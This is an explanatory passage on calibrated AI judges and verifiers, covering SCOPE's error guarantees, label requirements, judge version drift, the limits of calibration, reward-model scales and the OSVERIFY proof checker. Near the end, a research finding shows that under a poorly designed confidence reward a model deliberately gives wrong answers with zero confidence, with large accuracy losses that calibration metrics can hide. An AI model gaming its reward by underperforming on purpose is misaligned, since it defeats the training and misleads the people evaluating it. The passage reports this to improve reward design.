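*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a different test and a different confidence score. AI judges often favour an answer because of its position, so SCOPE presents each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities that the judge gives to the same answer. An answer that gets 0.95 in both positions averages 0.95, which SCOPE treats as a confident verdict, while one that gets 0.95 when shown first and 0.15 when shown second averages 0.55, which it treats as very uncertain. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the average p, −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], which peaks at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

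The test uses a running total. Each wrong verdict that the system keeps adds 1 − α, each right one subtracts α, and an undecided case changes nothing. With α = 0.10, nine right verdicts offset one error. The expected change per case is zero or less exactly when the error rate among kept verdicts is at most α. Badshah and colleagues call this a linearized loss because it replaces a ratio (errors divided by kept verdicts) with a sum, which is more stable when the system keeps few verdicts.

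SCOPE requires a total of −1 or lower on the calibration set, to leave a margin for a new case. The next verdict can add at most 1 − α, so the total stays below zero even if that verdict is wrong. SCOPE uses the most lenient threshold that meets this condition. With α = 0.10 and 320 kept verdicts, the condition allows 31 errors, while the binomial test with δ = 0.1 allows 24.

SCOPE is more permissive because its guarantee is weaker. *Trust or Escalate* limits the chance that a user's particular calibration set produces a bad threshold. SCOPE's guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the user might have drawn, so a particular user's error rate can easily exceed the target. On the MT-Bench comparisons of chatbot answers, a judge trained for such comparisons had an average error rate of 9.8% across random splits, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points.

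Even the average guarantee can fail, as verifier A shows. Suppose its operator wants at most 5% errors, which A cannot achieve at any threshold. With α = 0.05, 20 accepted patches without an error bring the total to −1, and as noted earlier, A's top-scoring patches produce such a lucky sample about 27% of the time. SCOPE then approves a threshold at which at least 6.25% of accepted patches are wrong. Runs in which SCOPE accepts nothing do not lower the average, because the average counts only accepted cases.

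The flaw is in the proof, which treats the calibration cases and the new case as interchangeable at the chosen threshold. They are not, because SCOPE chose a threshold at which the calibration cases did well. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) states that the standard guarantee for this family of methods can fail arbitrarily badly if the loss can both rise and fall as the threshold changes, as SCOPE's running total can. However, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that when the user chooses from a finite list of thresholds, the possible excess over the target grows only with the logarithm of the list's length and shrinks as the calibration set grows.

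### The score decides the coverage

In experiments, SCOPE came very close to its target. Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 human-labelled comparisons from each of three benchmarks and used half for calibration, over 1,000 random splits. With a target of 10%, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge on every benchmark. Coverage varied much more:

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
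|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

The guarantee fixes the error rate, and the quality of the judge and its score determines how many cases the system can decide at that rate. On JudgeBench, a harder set of comparisons involving reasoning, mathematics and code, the smallest judge decided only 2.3% of cases.

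Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE accepts up to 2.4 times as many judgments as simpler methods. This figure comes from the smallest judge on MT-Bench, where a threshold set by the observed error rate covered 10.2% of cases. That baseline used the judge's probability from a single order of the answers. The −1 requirement can only make a threshold stricter, so the gain must come from SCOPE's better score. Badshah and colleagues also found that *Trust or Escalate* covered only 17% to 23% of MT-Bench, but they gave it a confidence score with three possible values, and it met a stronger guarantee.

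More recent judges show the same dependence on the score. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of AI agents' task attempts a judge could reject automatically if at most 10% of the rejected attempts were successful. On web tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol could reject 70% of all attempts and Claude Sonnet 5 could reject 50%. On tool-use dialogues, neither could reject any. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for the job could reject 59% on web tasks and 30% on tool-use dialogues.

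Across their seven datasets, a simple formula predicted the best coverage that any of their own judges reached:

coverage ≈ 1.08 × (1 − π)(2A − 1) − 0.05

π is the share of attempts that succeed, and A is the area under the untrained judge's ROC curve. For the web tasks, with π = 0.26 and A = 0.897, the formula gives 0.58, and the best trained judge reached 0.585. Seven datasets is a small sample, but a team could estimate π and A from a few hundred labelled cases before training a judge. These results are for rejection; automatic acceptance rarely met a practical error limit on the same data, so an operator who wants to release outputs without reading them should expect lower coverage.

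### The price in labels

A guarantee requires labelled cases, and a low error rate requires many. If the true accepted-error rate were α, the chance of n accepted cases containing no errors would be (1 − α)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of α or higher with confidence 1 − δ, that chance has to be at most δ, which gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At 90% confidence this is about 2.3/α, so dividing the error rate by 10 multiplies the number of labels by 10:

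| Accepted-error rate to certify | No errors, 90% confidence | No errors, 95% confidence | One error, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 38 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 388 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 3,889 |

These figures are for accepted cases. A's strict setting accepts 32% of patches, so an operator who labelled patches at random would need to label about 720 to get 230 accepted ones. An operator who has already chosen a threshold can avoid most of this work by labelling only patches that score above it.

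The table's figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if the sample contains almost no errors. If a verifier's true accepted-error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 230 accepted cases has only a 32% chance of containing no errors. An attempt to certify a 1% limit with the first 230 cases will therefore usually fail, even though the verifier meets that limit.

SCOPE's guarantee is weaker but needs fewer cases. If there are no errors among the accepted cases, its condition requires 1/α of them, which is 10 for a target error rate of 10%, 100 for 1% and 1,000 for 0.1%. Badshah and colleagues found that, for a 10% target, 200 to 500 calibration cases gave nearly the same coverage as 1,000. A 1% target would need far more.

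### What the guarantee leaves out

The guaranteed error rate is an average over accepted cases. A's strict setting passes the binomial test at 10%, yet in the earlier example 15 of the 25 database patches it accepts are wrong. An operator who wants a guarantee for database patches has to collect and label a separate calibration set of them.

The human labels may also be wrong. Badshah and colleagues flipped some calibration labels at random and found that SCOPE accepted fewer judgments. With 10% of labels flipped, the smallest judge's coverage of MT-Bench fell from about 25% to 1.5%, and its true error rate fell to 2%. Random mistakes mostly make a good judge look worse than it is, whereas mistakes that the labellers share with the verifier make it look better. If reviewers overlooked half of the 20 wrong patches that A accepts at its strict setting, the observed error rate would be 3.1%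 instead of 6.25%. A larger sample labelled in the same way would increase confidence in the wrong figure.

Both methods assume *exchangeability*, which means that swapping calibration cases with new cases would not change any probabilities. Independent random draws from one source satisfy this. The binomial bound needs the cases to be independent, which is a stronger condition. Exchangeability fails if new cases are harder than the calibration cases. When Badshah and colleagues set thresholds on RewardBench, the easiest of their three main benchmarks, and applied them to the other two, error rates were 15% to 20% instead of 10%. When they set thresholds on the harder benchmarks and applied them to RewardBench, error rates were 3.5% to 6.7%, so the guarantee held but the system withheld verdicts it could have kept.

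The guarantee can still hold when the models being evaluated change. *Trust or Escalate* calibrated its method on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though with a target of 85% agreement, coverage fell from 63% to 55%. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that when a calibration is reused for different models, even moderate differences in how the judge treats them can materially distort estimates of their accuracy, and distort comparisons between them even more.

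Repeated attempts at the same task can also invalidate the guarantee. If an agent tries to make the same booking five times, the attempts tend to succeed or fail together, so their five labels carry less information than labels from five different tasks. One of Gan and colleagues' datasets has 512 attempts at 32 web tasks, which they estimate carry only as much information as about 39 independent cases. A threshold that decided 98% of the attempts passed a standard binomial test with an error limit of 20%. When they drew new sets of tasks at random from the same 32, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the draws, although the test was supposed to keep this to at most 5%.

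Gan and colleagues' alternative resamples whole tasks and approves a threshold only if the error rate stays within the limit in nearly all of the resampled sets. In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, it approved a threshold whose true error rate was over the limit in at most 1% of trials. The method is approximate, and its guarantee has not been proven for small samples. The evidence against the standard test is also limited, because the test failed on one real dataset but they could not make it fail in simulation.

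### When the judge or the cases change

A threshold can also become invalid after deployment. Rabanser and Papernot list shifts in the data as one reason selective systems fall short of their ideal trade-off between accuracy and coverage. The judge may change too, often because its provider releases a new version.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top-scoring 30% changed with the version. Some of this was noise, since rescoring with the same version also changed the selection, but switching to the new version added 12 to 35 percentage points beyond that noise. The direction of the shift was also unpredictable, as Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. If a judge becomes more lenient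 and the threshold stays the same, the system accepts more outputs, and no one can tell from its records whether the extra ones are good.

Recalibration fixes some of these changes. A new mapping between the two GPT versions' scores, fitted on 48 reference proposals, reduced their disagreement at the acceptance boundary from 33% to 19%. No mapping could help with the new version of Mistral-Small, which gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before any switch. The operator should not deploy the new version if its scores have bunched together, and should rescore the cases or keep the old version if the ranking has changed by more than the usual noise. If only the general level of the scores has moved, recalibrating is enough. Zhang and Yang set the audit's cut-offs after seeing some of the data and have tested them on only two later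 pairs of models.

Changes in the cases are harder to detect without new labels. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines judge scores recalibrated in one subject area and then used in another. It proves that the difference in the judge's accuracy between the two areas is not enough to tell whether the recalibrated scores are still valid, and provides a test that can reject those scores using labelled cases from the new area.

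If scores drop in a running system, either the outputs have become worse or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates the two by having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. Since these items stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the judge.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes weekly checks of a judge in a commercial system. Human raters label about 300 explanations, with extra weight on new catalogue items, where drift is most likely. The team compares the judge with individual raters and allows it more leeway in weeks when the raters disagree more. The judge stayed within the range of the human raters throughout a large online trial, so the team never had to retune it. A sample of 300 can reveal a large change, but even 300 accepted cases with no errors would only be enough to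 certify an accepted-error rate of 1%, not 0.1%.

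## What calibrating scores can and cannot do

Recalibration can restore the meaning of a threshold after a judge's scores have moved. Operators may also hope that it will reduce errors without lowering coverage, but the most common methods cannot do this. To see why, suppose that verifier A gives only three different scores and that all of them are too high:

| A's score | Patches | Correct | Share correct |
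|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 320 | 300 | 93.75% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| 0.60 | 380 | 60 | 15.8% |

Researchers usually measure such discrepancies by the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the cases into bins by score, compare the share correct in each bin with the average score there, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share correct − average score|

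For A, the ECE is 0.32 × 0.0525 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.38 × 0.442, or about 0.23. Replacing the three scores with 0.9375, 0.80 and 0.158 would reduce it to zero. Giving every patch a score of 0.60 would also reduce it to zero, as in the earlier example of a calibrated but useless verifier. A verifier with an ECE of zero can therefore have any ROC curve, including the diagonal.

The ECE can also be low when the highest scores, which matter most to an operator with a strict threshold, are poorly calibrated. If 1% of candidates score 0.99 and half of those are wrong, they add only about 0.005 to the ECE. The operator should check calibration above the threshold separately.

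### Why rescaling leaves the accepted set unchanged

Let s(x) be the score of candidate x, t the threshold, and φ any strictly increasing function. A strictly increasing function preserves order, so

s(x) ≥ t exactly when φ(s(x)) ≥ φ(t)

The same candidates pass threshold t on the old scale and φ(t) on the new one, so coverage, T, F and precision don't change. Since this holds for every t, the ROC curve doesn't change either. Platt scaling, a common calibration method that passes scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, is normally a rescaling of this kind.

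Calibration can still appear to improve precision if the operator keeps the threshold at the same number. With the original scores and a threshold of 0.9, A accepts 620 patches with a precision of 87.1%. After calibration, only the top group scores above 0.9, so A accepts 320 patches with a precision of 93.75%. The operator could have got the same result by raising the threshold on the original scores to 0.97. To compare scores fairly before and after calibration, the operator has to use the same coverage.

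Some calibration methods are not strictly increasing, and these can make selection worse. Histogram binning gives all scores in an interval the same new value. If one interval contained both 0.99 and 0.95, all 620 patches in A's top two groups would get a perfectly calibrated score of 0.871. But an operator who wanted to accept only 320 of them would have to pick at random, and precision would be 87.1% instead of 93.75%. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for this reason, although they also list it among the methods that leave the accepted set unchanged. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, can also create ties.

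### The gap to a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot compare selective systems with a perfect ordering, in which every correct output ranks above every wrong one. If a is the share of all outputs that are correct, the perfect ordering has an accuracy of 100% up to coverage a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. For the patches, a is the base rate of 0.60:

| Setting of A | Coverage | Precision | Perfect ordering | Gap |
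|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 32% | 93.75% | 100% | 6.25 points |
| Lenient | 62% | 87.1% | 96.8% | 9.7 points |

They attribute the gap to five sources:

- **Noise in the task.** The available information does not settle the right answer in some cases.
- **Approximation error.** The model that produces the answers falls short of the best possible predictor.
- **Ranking error.** The system accepts the wrong cases. This is the average chance of being correct among the best cases at a given coverage, minus the average among the cases the system accepts.
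- **Statistical noise.** A finite test sample gives an imprecise estimate, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- **Practical slack.** Training stops short of the optimum, or the new cases differ from the training data.

Rescaling the scores cannot reduce the ranking error, because it does not change which cases the system accepts at a given coverage.

Under the paper's definitions, the gap can be larger than the sum of these parts, contrary to its theorem. Suppose a model always answers "yes". In half of the cases the right answer is certainly "no", and in the other half it is "yes" with a probability of 60%, so the model is right 30% of the time. If the system accepts 30% of cases and all of them are certain errors, the gap is 100 points. The ranking error is 60 points, but noise and approximation error are both zero by the paper's formulas. The noise formula covers only accepted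 cases, and here all the noise is in the rejected ones. The approximation formula compares the model's chance of being right with the chance that the right answer is "yes", and these are the same for a model that always answers "yes". The gap does exactly equal the ranking error plus the shortfall that would remain if the system ranked cases by their true chance of being correct, which here is 60 + 40 points. The five sources are still a useful checklist, and the argument about rescaling does not depend on the theorem.

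The main calibration experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and three neural networks of different sizes. The baseline confidence score was the probability of the most likely class. Rabanser and Papernot compared it with three alternatives:

- *Temperature scaling* divides the network's raw outputs (its logits) by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It lowered the ECE for every network but left the gap almost unchanged.
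- *Self-adaptive training* relabels uncertain examples while the network is learning. It slightly improved both calibration and the gap.
- A *deep ensemble* averages five independently trained networks. It reduced the gap the most.

The pattern also held on two other image datasets and in a small test on multiple-choice questions, which used an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters. An ensemble changes the answers as well as the confidence scores, so its advantage can't all be credited to better ranking. The paper acknowledges a similar difficulty with methods that alter training.

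The language-model test also suggests that much of the gap can come from the questions themselves. Gemma's gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, averaged 0.107 over all coverage levels, but it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. The split was based on agreement between humans and language models, so some of the "noisy" questions may be hard for the models rather than noisy.

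Rabanser and Papernot found that classifiers' accuracy fell further below what a perfect ordering would give when the data shifted. They tested photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions, and tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. As the corruption became more severe, the gap grew and confidence became a poorer guide to which cases were easy. An operator could recalibrate on labelled cases from the new source, but a simple rescaling would not improve the ranking.

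### When temperature scaling changes the order

When a verifier chooses between two classes, such as "pass" and "fail", temperature scaling cannot change how cases rank by confidence. The confidence in the more likely class is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)), where Δ is the difference between the two logits and T here is the temperature. A case with a larger Δ therefore has higher confidence at every temperature.

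With three or more classes, confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two cases:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

In the second case, the top two classes are nearly tied and the third is far behind. Raising the temperature makes that third class more likely, but it increases the probability of the two moderately unlikely classes in the first case even more, so the order of the two cases reverses.

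They argue that such swaps are rare because the two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures. This argument understates the effect, because the order stays reversed after the crossing. In the example, it is reversed at every temperature above about 1.7. Their experiments are better evidence that the overall effect is small.

### Calibrating each group separately

Calibration can improve the ranking if it uses information that the score leaves out. A's score for database patches is a good example. A gives 25 of them the same top score of 0.99 as 295 other patches, although they are much less reliable. Calibrating the two kinds of patch separately gives:

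| A's score | Database patches: share correct | Other patches: share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40% | 98.3% |
| 0.95 | 71% | 81% |

The database patches with the top score now rank below the non-database patches that scored 0.95. If the operator replaces those 25 database patches with 25 of these non-database patches, coverage stays at 32% and expected precision rises from 93.75% to about 97%. Accepting only the 295 top-scoring non-database patches gives an expected precision of 98.3%, higher than any threshold on A's original score could achieve. This does not contradict the proof above, because the two new scales are not a single function of the original score.

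The operator has to know which groups matter and have enough labels for each. An estimate based on 25 database patches is very uncertain. Rabanser and Papernot, building on work by Gollakota and colleagues, describe a way to look for such problems without naming the groups in advance. A second model is trained to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If it predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, then that confidence is wrong for some identifiable kind of case, and the ranking can probably improve.

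On CIFAR-100, the second model did much better than the baseline confidence and the temperature-scaled version, but almost no better than self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On photographs of car models, it did better than all of these except the ensemble. The equivalent test for a verifier is to train a model on labelled candidates to predict the verifier's errors, then check on new candidates whether its predictions add any information beyond the verifier's score.

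### Reward-model scores across prompts

Many reward models have a separate scale problem for every prompt, because developers train them on comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probability unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the constant can differ from one prompt to the next, because the training data contain only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The training objective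 therefore doesn't make a score of 3 mean the same thing on two prompts.

Suppose a reward model scores one correct and one wrong answer to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The model picks the correct answer on both prompts, each time with a probability of σ(2), or 88%. But a threshold of 2 accepts both answers to prompt 1 and neither answer to prompt 2, so T and F are both 0.5. No threshold accepts both correct answers without also accepting a wrong one. If the operator subtracts each prompt's average, the correct answers score 1 and the wrong ones −1, and a threshold of 0 separates them.

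Subtracting the average works here because the difference between the prompts is arbitrary, but it can do harm if the difference reflects difficulty. If both answers to prompt 2 were wrong, the better one would still score 1 after the adjustment and pass. A reward model uses the same network for every prompt, so its scores may carry some information about difficulty even though the training objective does not require it. An operator needs labelled answers from many prompts to check whether they do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer before using reward scores for routing or safety decisions. The layer needs information about the prompt as well as the score to correct differences between prompts.

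Another approach is to train on absolute ratings from the start. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected about 186,000 chatbot replies and used a language model to infer from the conversation how satisfied each user was, on a scale from 1 to 4. Its reward model estimates the probabilities that the rating is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The model's score is the expected rating, which equals 1 plus the sum of those probabilities.

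They then tested whether one threshold would work across conversations, using 948 replies with positive or negative feedback. WildReward had a clearly larger area under the ROC curve than the Bradley–Terry models they tested. But the comparison favours WildReward because its training and test data came from the same collection of conversations and the same labelling process. Comparing it with Bradley–Terry models trained on those conversations would have better tested whether absolute ratings explained the difference.

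### What score margins reveal

The difference between two answers' scores is easier to interpret than either score alone, because any constant that the prompt adds to both scores cancels out. Peng and colleagues used this margin as a measure of confidence on RM-Bench, a benchmark on which reward models choose between two answers. They fitted Platt scaling on half of the pairs and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half. The error was 2.8% for WildReward and 8.8% for ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference data.

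Keeping only the pairs with a margin of at least 0.2 raised WildReward's accuracy to 87%, from 77% or 78% on all pairs, depending on model size. About half of the pairs remained, so accuracy on the other half must have been a little below 70%. Platt scaling did not contribute to this improvement, because an equivalent threshold on the scaled margin would keep the same pairs.

*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar relationship in an AI judge. The judge first gives a one-token verdict, A or B, and its confidence is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of the two verdicts. Accuracy rose steadily with this margin on general, coding and mathematics comparisons. If the margin is below 5, the judge writes a short reflection and gives a new verdict.

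| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| Reflection when the margin is below 5 | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Reflection every time | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

Reflecting on the low-margin cases gave about 70% of the average improvement. The rest came from cases with a margin of at least 5, where the judge gave its verdict a probability of more than 99%. On JudgeBench, reflecting on these cases too added 2.5 points. Some of the judge's most confident verdicts were therefore wrong, and raising or lowering their stated probabilities would not have identified which ones.

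A large margin also means only that one answer looks better than the other, and both may be wrong. An operator who wants to accept or withhold individual outputs still needs a score with an absolute meaning, or a reference answer of known quality to compare them against.

A judge that is calibrated when it compares two answers may not be calibrated when it chooses among more. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) prove that a model with calibrated probabilities for complete rankings also has calibrated probabilities for pairs, but that the reverse does not hold. A pairwise judge's confidence in the best of 20 answers therefore needs a separate check before anyone relies on it. Across reward models, they also found that better calibration correlated strongly, but not perfectly, with higher benchmark accuracy.

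### Training models to state their confidence

Instead of adjusting scores afterwards, developers can train a model to state how likely its answer is to be correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Ordinary training of this kind gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Their method, RLCR, subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence:

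reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the model's expected score is highest when it states q = p, and that score is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

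The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. One version trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. Another trained on mathematics problems. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures ranking, and the ECE:

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: AUC | HotpotQA: ECE | Mathematics: AUC | Mathematics: ECE |
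|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Separately trained classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

After ordinary training, the model answered 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Its ECE was 0.37, the same as its error rate, as it would be if the model stated 100% confidence every time. Changing every stated confidence to 63% would remove nearly all of the calibration error, but the AUC would stay at 0.50.

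On HotpotQA, the probability of the answer's tokens ranked answers best, even though it was very poorly calibrated. It may be at least as useful as RLCR's stated confidence for an operator who only wants to accept the most reliable half of the answers. On mathematics, the separate classifier and RLCR had the same ECE, but the classifier ranked answers much better.

Ranking also transferred to new datasets better than calibration did. When Damani and colleagues tested the HotpotQA version of RLCR on six other datasets, its AUC within each dataset averaged 0.68, almost the same as on HotpotQA, but its average ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. An operator with some labels from a new dataset could correct much of this calibration error by rescaling the scores.

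A badly designed confidence reward can make a model's answers worse. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs. Here q is the model's stated confidence, y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the probability that it is correct. If the reward is only the penalty −(q − y)², a model can earn the maximum by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. If the reward adds a point for correctness but doubles the penalty, an honest answer with confidence p earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below one half, so on hard questions the model does better by failing on purpose with zero confidence, which earns zero.

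These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5 (3B) on HotpotQA questions with some of the sources removed:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. If a report gave only the calibration error, such a model could look like an improvement. Tan and colleagues also identify reward designs that avoid this problem but differ in whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. In most of their tests, the models' stated confidence was biased in the expected direction. An operator with labelled data could correct a consistent bias of this kind after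 training.

### What calibrated scores are good for

With calibrated scores, an operator can calculate the acceptance threshold directly from costs. Suppose a wrong patch costs 10 times as much as a review. Under Chow's rule, the operator should accept patches with at least a 90% chance of being correct. Applied to A's original scores, this threshold accepts the 300 patches that score 0.95, although only 80% of them are correct. The total cost is then 1,180 reviews per 1,000 patches. With calibrated scores, the same threshold accepts only the top group, and the cost falls to 880 reviews. If the cost of an error later changes, the operator can calculate a new threshold without searching through labelled data again.

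Calibration also makes scores from different verifiers comparable. Suppose a second verifier checks documentation changes, and 99% of the changes it scores at 0.95 are correct. A shared threshold of 0.97 on the original scores would withhold these changes and accept A's top-scoring patches, which are less reliable. Calibrating each verifier separately ranks the documentation changes above those patches. Each verifier's own ranking stays the same, but the combined ranking improves, as it did when the operator subtracted a different constant for each prompt.

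An operator can also use the same scores to forecast errors before anyone has labelled the new cases. If A accepts 320 patches with a calibrated score of 0.9375, the operator should expect about 20 of them to be wrong. This forecast depends on the calibration, which may fail when the patches change.

An operator who uses one verifier and has a fixed limit on errors may not need calibrated scores, because the binomial test described earlier depends on the order of the scores, not their values.

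## How verifiers are made to discriminate better, and how to show that they do

Rescaling A's scores doesn't change which patches it ranks highest. An operator who wants fewer errors without losing correct patches needs a verifier that ranks them differently. Suppose verifier B accepts 90% of the correct patches and 5% of the wrong ones:

| Verifier | T | F | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Coverage | Precision |
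|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lenient | 0.90 | 0.20 | 540 | 80 | 62% | 87.1% |
| A, strict | 0.50 | 0.05 | 300 | 20 | 32% | 93.75% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 540 | 20 | 56% | 96.4% |

B lets through as many wrong patches as strict A but accepts 240 more correct ones. It accepts as many correct patches as lenient A, and its coverage is lower only because it withholds 60 more wrong ones. Its precision is also higher than A can reach at any threshold. On the ROC plot, B's point lies directly above strict A's and directly left of lenient A's.

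### Proposing errors, then checking each one

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the checking of mathematical proofs written by AI. An expert reviews every proof their verifier accepts, but the proofs it rejects are lost. Because valid proofs of hard problems are rare, the main constraint is on how many of them the verifier may reject. If the limit is 5%, for example, the verifier should keep T, the share of valid proofs it accepts, at 0.95 or above and make F, the share of invalid proofs it accepts, as low as possible. The number of proofs an expert has to read for each valid one is then 1 divided by the verifier's precision.

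The simplest way to get a graded score from an AI judge is to ask it many times whether the whole solution is valid and count the rejections. Nie and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and found that extra votes soon stopped helping. With at most 5% of valid solutions wrongly rejected, going from 16 votes to 64 changed the share of invalid solutions rejected from 41.4% to 39.7% on one benchmark and left it at 35.6% on another. More votes only give a more precise estimate of how often the judge rejects a solution, so they can't separate a valid solution from an invalid one if the judge rejects both 80% of the time.

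Their method, OSVERIFY, divides the work into two tasks, looking for possible errors and deciding whether each one is real:

1. A language model splits the solution into two parts, then splits each part again unless it is already too small.
2. The model lists possible errors in the whole solution and in each part, always with the full problem and solution in view.
3. A validator, by default the same model with different instructions, examines one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution, and repeats this 16 times.
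4. The solution's score is the largest share of "serious" verdicts that any of its proposed errors receives. OSVERIFY rejects the solution if this score reaches the threshold.

The method uses the largest share because one serious error is enough to invalidate a proof. As a result, a valid proof can be rejected because the validator wrongly confirms a single proposed error. If a valid proof receives five proposed errors, and the validator has an independent 2% chance of wrongly confirming each one, the proof has a 9.6% chance of rejection.

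Nie and colleagues also trained the validator by reinforcement learning on 1,687 proposed errors, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label. Every error proposed in a valid solution counted as not serious. For invalid solutions, a model with access to a reference answer decided which proposed errors were serious. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while losing at most 5% of the valid ones, all with gpt-oss-120b:

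| Benchmark | Voting (16 votes) | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If 1 in 20 solutions were valid, then based on the Putnam100 figures, an expert would read about 13 solutions for each valid one after voting, 7 after OSVERIFY, and 3 after OSVERIFY with the trained validator.

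OSVERIFY makes more model calls than voting, but the extra computation doesn't explain its advantage. When both methods had a budget of about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, voting rejected 41.4% of invalid solutions and OSVERIFY rejected 86.2%.

The trained validator's result on Putnam100 should be read with more caution. Its valid solutions are the official ones, while AI models wrote all the invalid ones, so a verifier could do well partly by recognizing the writing style. Many of the training examples also come from the same competition. On Hard2Verify, where AI models wrote every solution, training brought no improvement. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the proposer, which had already found as many of the errors as it could.

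They also report that the area under the ROC curve on FirstProof-Eval was 0.68 for judging whole solutions and 0.90 for judging proposed errors, which supports the idea that checking a specific error is easier than finding one. But the 0.68 measures how well the judge separates 35 valid solutions from 59 invalid ones, using human labels. The 0.90 measures how well it separates serious errors from other proposed errors, using labels from GPT-6 Astra, so it is not a measure of how well OSVERIFY ranks whole solutions.

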